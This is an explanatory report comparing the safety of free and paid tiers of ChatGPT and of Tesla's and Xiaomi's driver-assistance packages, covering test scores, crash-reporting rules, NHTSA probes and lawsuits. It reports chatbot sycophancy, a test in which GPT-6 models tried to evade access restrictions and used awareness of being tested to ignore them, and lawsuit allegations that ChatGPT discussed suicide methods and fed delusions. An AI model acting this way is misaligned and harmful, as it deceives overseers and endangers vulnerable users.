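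The results were different in tests of factual accuracy. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where mistakes could do the most harm, the free and paid models performed about equally well. Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol made roughly 60% fewer. On two other sets of prompts, drawn from fact-heavy conversations and from answers that users had reported as wrong, Sol again made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, but Luna made only about 30% fewer. All these prompts were unusually hard, and error rates are lower in everyday use.

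After The Decoder reported in August that OpenAI was restricting free users to its weakest model, OpenAI replied that their new default was better than the old one. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* accepted this but said that free users no longer had any access to the company's best reasoning models. Both claims were correct. Whether free users are safer than before depends on how Luna compares with GPT-5.5 Instant. But a free user who has read about the health scores of OpenAI's best model needs to know how far Luna is behind Sol, and that gap changed at least twice in two months. The two tiers were about equal in June but no longer were by the middle of July.

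华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports a decline in one safety score with the next change of model. It cites OpenAI's October report, in which GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on a test of whether the model discourages users under 18 from depending on it emotionally, down from its predecessor's 0.927. These tests are deliberately hard, so the scores do not measure how often teenagers' ordinary chats go wrong. But the drop shows that an update can make the model less safe for free users in one respect while making it better at most other things.

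### Sycophancy among free and paying users

OpenAI has once published separate figures for free and paying users, on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering people or agreeing with them when it should not. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that in early trials with real users, gpt-5-main, the fast model in GPT-5, was sycophantic less often than GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

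OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these reductions do not show which group encountered more sycophancy afterwards. If GPT-4o had been equally sycophantic to both groups, free users would encounter 31% of the original amount and paying users 25%, which is about a quarter more for free users. But if GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 4% of replies to free users and 6% of replies to paying users, the new rates would be 1.24% and 1.5%, and paying users would still encounter more sycophancy despite the larger reduction.

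OpenAI reported different figures for free and paying users of the same model. The two groups may ask different questions, or write in ways that invite more or less flattery. If so, a company could give every tier the same model and still find different rates of harm, which a single test score would not show. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and gave no margin of error, so the six-point difference may also be due to chance.

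The same system card reports a sycophancy test in which both models answered a fixed set of messages. On this test, where lower scores are better, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, scored 0.040, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. The choice between the two GPT-5 models therefore made much less difference than the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and free users got GPT-5 too.

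### Whether smaller models are less safe

Free tiers usually run on smaller models. Evidence on whether a model's size predicts its safety is mixed, and the results depend on what counts as a failure.

The GPT-5 card shows this with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that the models answered without searching the web. It gives the share of questions that each model got right and wrong. The rest are questions the model declined to answer, and from these shares one can work out how often a model was wrong when it did answer:

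| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

The mini model, which took over in ChatGPT when a user reached a limit, was safer than the full model by the number of wrong answers, because it declined more than half the questions. But more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so users had more reason to check them. Someone who trusted it as much as the full model would make mistakes.

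Training seems to have mattered at least as much as size here. OpenAI o4-mini, the model that gpt-5-thinking-mini replaced, answered about as many questions correctly (24%), but it declined almost none and got 75% wrong. Developers can evidently train a small model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, even if it answers no more of them correctly.

The free and paid models scored nearly the same on the August card's tests involving users in distress. OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and measured the share of replies that followed its safety policies. On mental health, Sol scored 0.981 and Luna 0.977. On self-harm, Sol scored 0.901 and Luna 0.911, both below the 0.967 scored by the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In these simulated conversations about self-harm, both tiers therefore broke the policies roughly three times as often as that model. OpenAI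 saw no such increase in trials with real users and said it would look into the discrepancy.

Paying users might get different results from these, because OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting. It also tested the models without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. The results show that Luna's training for these situations was about as good as Sol's, which is reassuring about the free tier, but they don't show how either plan performs as a whole.

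The smaller model did better in one test, described in the Chinese article on the October report, of whether a model tries to get around restrictions on what it may access. GPT-6 Sol tried in 28% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%. A weaker model may see fewer ways around a restriction, or it may be less inclined to look for them. OpenAI warned that the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes use that as a reason to ignore a restriction, so the percentages may not carry over to real use.

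Stanford SPIRALS also found that larger models, newer models and models with more time to reason did not consistently do better on behaviour linked to delusions, and in some categories they did worse.

Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, has a clearer threshold. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Junyuan Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as fairness and privacy. Models stored at four bits per parameter were about as trustworthy as the originals, but at three bits they were markedly worse. A provider may therefore be able to compress a model moderately without making it less safe, though the models tested are now old and the threshold may have moved.

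These tests give little support to the idea that cheaper tiers are generally less safe. Free ChatGPT did clearly worse than the paid model with psychotic prompts in 2025 and did worse on clinicians' questions in August 2026, but it matched the paid model on self-harm and high-stakes facts. Someone who wants to know whether a tier is safe for a particular use needs a test of that tier for that use, with a report that identifies the tier.

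### Which ChatGPT a study tested

In a 2025 review in JAMA Network Open, Bright Huo and colleagues found that 136 of 137 studies of health advice from chatbots did not give enough information to identify the version of the model. A doctor who reads in such a study that "ChatGPT" answered 90% of questions correctly cannot tell whether a patient on the free plan would get answers of the same quality.

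A version number does not always identify the model tested. *Quality of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Common Patient Questions About Peripheral Nerve Stimulation* evaluates answers from "ChatGPT-5.0", which could refer to any of GPT-5's variants, from the mini models to the pro setting. The "Free" label that Shen and colleagues used is also ambiguous, but they gave the dates and explained that they had no account, so a reader at least knows how they accessed the chatbot.

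Under the CHART statement, a 2025 checklist for studies of health advice from chatbots, researchers should report the model's name, version and date of release or last update, as well as when and how they questioned it. The release date is particularly useful for a name like GPT-5.6 Sol, which covers two builds.

Researchers comparing tiers should also record the plan, whether they were logged in, the reasoning setting, any model name ChatGPT displayed with each answer, and any notice of a usage limit. If a service does not reveal the model, researchers can at least state this so readers know that the result applies to the product as it was on the test date and may not hold for any particular model.

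## Crash records for different driving packages

A few hundred prompts were enough to find a difference between two tiers of ChatGPT, because chatbots give poor answers fairly often. Serious crashes are much rarer. By Tesla's own figures, its cars travel millions of miles between serious crashes with driver assistance on, so test-track driving could not measure each package's crash rate. The evidence has to come from public roads, and it only helps compare tiers if someone recorded which package was running.

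### What carmakers must report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply when a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

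A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it must also report tow-aways within five days and list lesser crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage must be listed too if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The federal record therefore includes a robotaxi scraping a bollard but not a private Tesla doing the same under Full Self-Driving (FSD).

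The 2025 amendment loosened the rules by adding the $1,000 threshold and ending the requirement to file a monthly report when there was nothing new, according to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It also seems to have narrowed the Level 2 rules. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek, describes the 2021 order as covering Level 2 crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. A tow alone no longer qualifies. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not quite comparable.

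NHTSA publishes separate crash data files for Level 2 driver-assistance systems and for automated driving systems, plus a third for crashes where the company did not say which type was on. Tesla's robotaxis are therefore separated from its private cars, but Autopilot, Enhanced Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) share a file because they are all Level 2. Cruise control by itself is Level 1, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover it.

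The order also does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have driven. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because its cars cover more miles. Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 so far by Electrek's count. Electrek acknowledges that this may not be a bad sign, because Tesla owners probably use driver assistance for more miles than other carmakers' customers do. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while a carmaker without such a connection may never hear about a crash unless the owner calls.

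### Whether an outsider can tell which package was on

The reporting form has a field for the system's name and version, but a company may ask NHTSA to withhold it as confidential business information. Companies may ask the same for only two other fields, the written narrative and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. NHTSA keeps the information private until its chief counsel rules on the request.

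Tesla withholds all three fields on virtually all its Level 2 reports, according to Electrek, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. Electrek says Tesla argues that disclosure would harm it financially. Tesla has made similar claims about data it supplied later. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the material it had marked on 22 reported crashes private.

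The public fields in federal crash records include the model year, which narrows down the car's computer, but they don't show which software the owner had bought. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell an Autopilot crash from an FSD crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described deaths that journalists had matched to federal records, but they could say only that one system or the other had been on.

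Electrek tries to infer the package from what the car was doing. If a Tesla was turning left at a junction with driver assistance on, the system was more likely FSD, because Autopilot only steers within a lane. This inference can be wrong, because the driver may have taken over up to 30 seconds before the crash and made the turn by hand. The manoeuvre is also little help in identifying the package on a motorway, where owners use both.

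Electrek also treats a crash at a stop sign as evidence that FSD was in use, because FSD is designed to obey stop signs. However, basic Autopilot does not stop for them, so the driver of a Tesla that runs one might equally have been using Autopilot and expecting too much of it. Inferring the package from the location assumes that people use each package only where it works, which is one of the things a study of misplaced trust would need to test.

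NHTSA sees the withheld fields, and its investigation documents identify a few of the crashes. The documents for two of its FSD inquiries list a total of 18 report numbers, less than half a percent of Tesla's reports. Anyone can look up these numbers in the public data.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented even Tesla from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA thinks this may have caused under-reporting for part of the period it was studying.

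### How Tesla files robotaxi crashes

Tesla reports its robotaxi crashes in the category for automated driving systems. The federal crash-reporting order includes a prototype in that category if its maker intends it to become an automated driving system, whether or not an employee is supervising it. The category's stricter reporting rules therefore applied even when Tesla had a monitor in the front seat.

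In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter analysis of NHTSA's data, Motorhead (2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 24 of them with no monitor in the car. At least some of the crash narratives are public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one about a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas.

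The narratives matter because the coded fields can mislead. Motorhead found five crashes in which, according to the narrative, a remote employee was driving the car. Tesla had filed all five with its system "verified engaged", and in two it had not marked a remote operator in the field for who was driving. "Verified engaged" could still be correct under the 30-second rule if the software had been on shortly before the crash. But anyone who counted crashes from the coded fields alone would attribute a human's driving to the software. Tesla does sometimes mark the field. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a report that the company classified as a remote operator collision.

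### Tesla's own safety statistics

Tesla has published crash rates since 2018, but for most of that time readers could learn little from them about individual packages. The early quarterly reports gave average miles between crashes for three groups: cars with Autopilot on, cars with only active safety features such as automatic braking, and cars with neither. According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023), Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit two new groups, with and without Autopilot.

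Tesla sorts all miles into Autopilot or manual driving, according to its description of its method for calculating crash rates, quoted by InsideEVs. FSD has no separate category, so Tesla must have either counted it in one of the two or left it out. *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (Kothari, 2024) covers one such report, in which Tesla claimed one crash for every 7.08 million miles on Autopilot. The quarterly rates also combined motorways with other roads.

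The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reported 0.18 crashes per million miles for Autopilot and 0.31 for FSD, using figures from Tesla's annual Impact Report. FSD's crash rate was 1.7 times as high, but the Autopilot miles were mostly on motorways and the FSD miles were all on other roads, so the comparison shows little about which system drives better.

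In November 2025 Tesla began publishing fuller figures for FSD (Supervised), which separate motorways from other roads, major collisions from minor ones, and North America from the rest of the world. The figures cover a rolling twelve months. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* called the split by road type a good start but criticised much else. In February 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles.

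*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains that a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. Tesla attributes a major collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office objects that the federal order uses a much longer window of 30 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 160 yards in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. The longer window includes crashes in which drivers switched the system off and then made their own mistake, while the shorter one may miss crashes in which drivers took over from a malfunctioning system and failed to recover. Either window is defensible, but counts made with different windows can't be combined.

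The two sets of counts are hard to reconcile. Motorhead's figures imply that the federal Level 2 data for the first nine months of 2025 include about 350 Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed, counting both Autopilot and FSD. Tesla's total of 830 is for FSD alone, over twelve months that probably overlap with most of that period. Crashes in Canada, crashes that fired seat-belt tensioners but no airbag, and late or missing reports could all account for part of the difference. The public data don't include the system name, so outsiders cannot work out how much each of these matters.

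Robotaxi and FSD crash rates are not directly comparable, because the robotaxi count includes minor scrapes and the FSD count does not. Motorhead put the driverless fleet's distance at nearly two million miles through September 2026, so its 24 crashes work out to about one every 80,000 miles. The FSD figure is one every 5.3 million miles.

### What Tesla compares itself with

Tesla's most striking safety claims depend on the comparison group. For the third quarter of 2025, EVMagz reported one crash every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 702,000 miles for the average American vehicle, a ninefold difference. But Koopman points out that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and that many cars lack safety features that every new car has. He adds that the Teslas without active safety features in Tesla's comparison were made before 2014, and are not new ones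 with the features turned off.

The national average for each type of road is also partly an estimate. Tesla says it splits the overall American rate between motorways and other roads using proportions from its own manually driven cars. It considers that fleet, which covers over 30 billion miles a year, reasonably representative. If other Americans have a larger share of their crashes on city streets than Tesla drivers do, the comparisons for both types of road will be wrong.

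A fairer comparison is between FSD and manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard named after the European rule for approving new vehicle technology, puts FSD's rate of major collisions 40% to 69% below theirs, depending on the type of road. The manually driven cars therefore have about 1.7 to 3.2 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD. That would still be a large benefit, but it is well short of ninefold.

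Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. Owners decide when to switch FSD on, and may drive themselves in snow or through confusing roadworks. When FSD makes a mistake, the driver often corrects it, so the crash rate is for the system and an attentive driver together. It would not apply to an owner who had stopped watching the road.

### A worked example of pooled rates

Suppose a carmaker sells two Level 2 packages. Drivers use the basic one mainly on motorways and the fuller one mainly on streets, and they drive 100 million miles with each. All the numbers are invented.

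| | Motorway miles | Motorway crashes per million miles | Street miles | Street crashes per million miles | All crashes | Overall rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic package | 90 million | 0.2 | 10 million | 2 | 38 | 0.38 |
| Fuller package | 40 million | 0.15 | 60 million | 1.5 | 96 | 0.96 |
| Whole brand | 130 million | 0.18 | 70 million | 1.57 | 134 | 0.67 |

The fuller package has a 25% lower crash rate on both kinds of road, yet its overall rate is 2.5 times higher. If $m$ is the share of miles on motorways, the overall rate is

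$$R = m\,r_m + (1-m)\,r_s$$

where $r_m$ and $r_s$ are the motorway and street rates. Streets are about ten times as dangerous per mile in this example, so a package that people use there will look bad whatever its quality. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The brand's pooled crash rate of 0.67 is higher than the basic package's own rate and lower than the fuller package's. Publishing the crash counts separately, 38 for the basic package and 96 for the fuller one, would mislead buyers more if they concluded that the basic package was safer. Buyers would also need each package's miles by road type. With those figures, one can calculate that the fuller package would have had 28.5 crashes on the basic package's roads, compared with the basic package's 38.

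An outsider would see 24 motorway crashes and 110 street crashes for this brand in the federal data, because the type of road is public. But they could not calculate any of the four underlying rates from those two numbers, because the package is withheld and mileage is not reported.

The same effect can produce a false trend. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the rates invented for the fuller package, this shift would raise its overall crash rate by 13% even if the software stayed the same.

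A shift that small cannot account for the whole increase in Tesla's reported crashes. Motorhead found that crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 160% on motorways, to 536, and by 186% elsewhere, to 414, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. More driving with the systems on must explain some of the increase. Motorhead presents these figures as evidence about FSD, but the federal data combine FSD with Autopilot. Dividing the figures by the FSD miles that Tesla publishes would include crashes from both packages but miles from only one.

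Even with reliable crash rates for each package, drivers would still have to decide how closely to watch. In the example, the fuller package crashes 7.5 times as often per mile on streets as the basic package does on motorways. A driver who learned to relax with the basic package on motorways, then upgraded and relaxed just as much in town, would be taking a greater risk even though the new system is better.

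### NHTSA's investigations

NHTSA's investigators can get the video and logs that the public data lack. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that the agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016. The agency has also run broader defect investigations. These usually begin with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall.

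| Subject | Opened | Counts | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | August 2021 | 956 crashes reviewed | Recall in December 2023; closed in April 2024, followed by a query into whether the recall had worked |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 9 crashes, 1 death | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 58 reports, including 14 crashes, at the start; 80 reports by December | Preliminary evaluation, with some of Tesla's answers due in April 2026 |
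| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | 4 reports, no crashes | NHTSA considering a petition to investigate |

The Autopilot investigation is the most thorough. NHTSA examined 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022 using onboard video and data logs. It also reviewed 510 from the following year, relying mainly on Tesla's narratives. It excluded about half of these crashes because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, or the crash had another cause. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds.

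NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do and that its checks on their attention were too weak. Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. The recall covered cars with only Autopilot and cars that also had FSD.

The visibility investigation covers how FSD behaves when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. The car is supposed to alert the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the visibility investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and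 that NHTSA had closed a separate investigation into a feature for moving a parked car remotely.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the third investigation in the table, mostly because cars had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. The first 58 reports included 23 injuries and no deaths. EVMagz reported that the total had reached 80 by December 2025: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 13 April to supply some of the data it had requested.

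Complaints are usually about errors that the driver noticed and survived, so they are a poor measure of how often FSD runs a red light. They can still show that an error is repeatable. Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

The agency is also auditing Tesla's reporting. NHTSA (2025) found numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crash, most of them from a period when the company had one or five days to file once it knew of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Electrek still listed Tesla as under investigation for its reporting in October 2026. Until the late reports arrive, the most recent months in the federal data may look safer than they were.

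In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for data much closer to what a comparison of tiers needs. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it told Tesla to supply its monthly mileage since July 2024, split between FSD, Autopilot, a motorway version called Navigate on Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. It also asked for the hardware in each car and the FSD version in each relevant crash. But it did not ask for mileage by road type. For the invented brand, mileage without that split would give the overall rates of 0.38 and 0.96, which rank the packages in the wrong order. Tesla could presumably supply the split, since its public figures for FSD already include one.

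### What crashes reveal about trust

A crash rate does not show whether drivers trusted a system too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one package makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99% of them. Another makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have relaxed and catch only 90%. Both crash once every million miles. The second group of drivers could avoid nine-tenths of their crashes by watching as closely as the first group. Crash and mileage data would not reveal this difference, because they leave out the mistakes that drivers caught.

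The records are even less informative about undertrust. A driver who never switches on a good system does not appear in its statistics, and any crash the system might have prevented counts as a manual-driving crash.

Video and logs are better evidence. If a hazard was in plain view for five seconds and the driver neither braked nor steered, the driver was probably relying on the car, although a tired driver may also stop watching without having any belief about the system. Such cases are good evidence that some people overtrusted Autopilot, but they don't show how common this was among the millions of drivers who did not crash.

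The poor-visibility crashes are more ambiguous. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or may not have known that they were responsible for stepping in. Drivers who didn't know they were responsible would have misunderstood what Level 2 means. But a driver who judged FSD accurately in clear weather could have crashed because the car gave no warning that it was impaired, and knowing more about the package might not have helped.

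None of these sources records where a driver's expectations came from. A person who fell asleep with Autopilot on might have come to trust it after watching a video of FSD, driving a friend's newer car, or using Autopilot itself for two years without incident. Only the first two would be trust transfer. To identify trust transfer, an investigator would have to ask the driver or find out which other packages the driver had used.

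If NHTSA released the system names, researchers could at least look for crashes in which drivers used a basic package for a task that only the fuller one can do, such as crashes where a driver ran a red light with basic Autopilot on. If such crashes were more common among drivers who had previously tried FSD than among those who hadn't, after adjusting for how much each group drove in towns, that would be fairly strong evidence that drivers had carried their trust in FSD over to basic Autopilot.

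## Single cases: which tier was in use and who could tell

Lawyers can ask a driver under oath what he expected his car to do, which crash databases don't record. They can also obtain logs that companies usually keep private. But they gather evidence to settle who should pay, so they establish which tier was in use only when it helps settle that question.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling, in eastern China, and caught fire, killing the three university students inside. According to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), the car had no lidar. It was the standard version, which cost 215,900 yuan (about $29,500).

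Xiaomi sold the SU7 with two driving systems, the cheaper Pilot Pro and the more expensive Pilot Max. TRT World reported that Pilot Max had lidar and could navigate city streets, while the standard version of the car came with Pilot Pro. Both systems offered motorway driving under the name Navigate on Autopilot, so someone who had watched the feature work in a friend's lidar-equipped SU7 would have found the same name in the standard version.

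Navigate on Autopilot was on shortly before the crash. According to driving data that Xiaomi released two days later, described in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the car approached roadworks at 116 km/h. The system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h. This took no more than three seconds, according to TechNode. At 116 km/h a car travels about 97 metres in that time. A driver who took 2.3 seconds to react, the average that TechNode cites, would have had about 23 metres left.

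The car's automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not help. Xiaomi said the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, but did not respond to barriers, cones or guardrails. A system that brakes for such objects may also brake when nothing is in the way.

Lidar might have made a difference, because it works in the dark. If it had detected the barrier from 200 metres away, the driver could have had about six seconds to react instead of three. But the software would also have had to respond by warning the driver or braking. To find out whether the tier mattered, investigators would need to drive both versions towards a similar barrier at night, at the same speed.

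Tongling's transport bureau set up a task force to investigate, but it does not appear to have published any findings, so most of what is publicly known comes from data that Xiaomi chose to release. According to those data, the driver was "slightly distracted" and had her hands off the wheel for part of the last eight minutes. No one can tell from them whether she knew that the car had the cheaper system or how she expected it to respond to a barrier.

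### Benavides v. Tesla

In the best-documented Tesla case, the driver survived and testified. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

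McGee seems to have misunderstood which tier he had. He testified that he bought the car because it came with the most advanced autonomous driving package. But both sides agreed that his package lacked the hardware for later software that would have let the car drive itself (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). The order calls the package simply Autopilot, while Gairola (2026) identifies it as Enhanced Autopilot, which then ranked below Full Self-Driving.

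Tesla had contributed to this confusion. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for full self-driving, and the company's website, including its Autopilot page, carried similar statements.

A more expensive package would probably not have prevented the crash. Tesla did not release a feature that stopped for stop signs until 2020, so in April 2019 even customers who had paid for Full Self-Driving did not have it. At the time, Full Self-Driving differed from McGee's lower tier mainly in the features Tesla had promised to add later.

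Each time McGee switched on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual said that Autosteer was only for motorways and similar roads, but the car let him use it on this road. The two sides disputed whether he had read the manual. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for ignoring warnings. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

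In Lee and See's terms, he distinguished between some of the car's functions. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at signs or traffic lights, and that he was responsible for watching the road. But he was wrong about the function that mattered in this case, as he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked car. He said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Fortune, 2025).

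### How claims about other Tesla technology entered the trial

Tesla asked the court to exclude Musk's public statements, arguing that they concerned only what people expected of full self-driving vehicles. Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in the same court's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. She found that Musk appeared to be discussing Autopilot generally, but she let Tesla object at trial to any statement that was clearly only about fully self-driving cars or future plans.

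Some of the statements were about the technology in McGee's car. In September 2016 Musk said that the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path, even "an alien spaceship", and that braking would probably work better with Autopilot on. A driver who believed that might well expect the car to stop for a parked Tahoe. Other publicity showed a car doing far more than McGee's could. Tesla told viewers of one promotional video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The company had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming.

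The court had no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims about the car. McGee thought he had probably watched some videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. Bloom admitted the promotional videos anyway, because one test of a defective design in Florida is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Publicity can shape that expectation whether or not a particular driver saw it.

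A jury applying this test can therefore hold a carmaker responsible for expectations that its publicity raised, without finding that the driver transferred trust from one tier to another. The verdict is not evidence that McGee transferred trust in this way. He may have formed his expectations from general publicity, or from using Autopilot for three months without a crash.

Tesla blamed McGee. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45-mile-an-hour limit that Autopilot applied on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it did not warn him about them or brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency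 braking.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict the following February. Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in July 2026. Business groups supporting Tesla argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that ordinary buyers would not have expected one to.

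In a separate case, Tesla owners sued in federal court in California over the company's claims about self-driving. The judge let buyers of Full Self-Driving sue as a class but refused to certify a class of Enhanced Autopilot buyers, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025). That suit concerned what customers had paid for, which depends on the package. The Florida case concerned what people expected a Tesla to do, and publicity for the whole brand could be relevant to that.

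### Lawsuits over long chatbot conversations

Complaints against chatbot companies usually name a model and a plan. Everything in them is an allegation unless a court finds it true or the company admits it.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out Matthew and Maria Raine's case against OpenAI after their son Adam died by suicide. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

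Two men who survived, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) published both complaints. In a fourth case, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, is suing Google over Gemini.

| Case | Alleged harm | Model named | Plan named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Death of a 16-year-old in April 2025 | GPT-4o | ChatGPT Plus, from at least January 2025 |
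| Brooks v. OpenAI | Delusions | GPT-4o | ChatGPT Plus |
| Irwin v. OpenAI | Delusions | GPT-4o | ChatGPT Plus |
| Gavalas v. Google | Death of an adult | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google AI Ultra |

In the three OpenAI cases, the lawyers mention the plan in nearly identical sentences to explain why they are suing the OpenAI company that managed the subscriptions. The Raines also mention the fee to show that Adam lost money. The lawyers do not argue in either place that a free user would have been safer.

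All four people were paying customers, but this is weak evidence that paid tiers are more dangerous. By Jutla's figures, only about one ChatGPT user in 18 subscribes, so the chance that three randomly chosen users would all be subscribers, as in the three OpenAI cases, is about 1 in 6,000. But people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day are more likely to hit the free plan's limits and pay, and more likely to come to harm on any plan. Four lawsuits are also a poor sample of everyone harmed.

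The name GPT-4o does not fully identify the model Adam Raine was using. He started using ChatGPT in September 2024, and the complaint does not give his plan for the first few months. At that time, ChatGPT moved free users to the smaller GPT-4o mini when they reached their GPT-4o limit, so some of the early replies he received may have come from GPT-4o mini.

The Raines allege that OpenAI also changed its instructions to its models. They say that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction to keep talking, and that in February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. If so, the safeguards changed while Adam was using ChatGPT, but the name GPT-4o stayed the same.

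The length of a conversation may matter more than the plan. The Raines' lawyers point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of single prompts about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI said on the day the family sued that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A subscription that raises usage limits could therefore increase a person's risk even if the model is no less safe.

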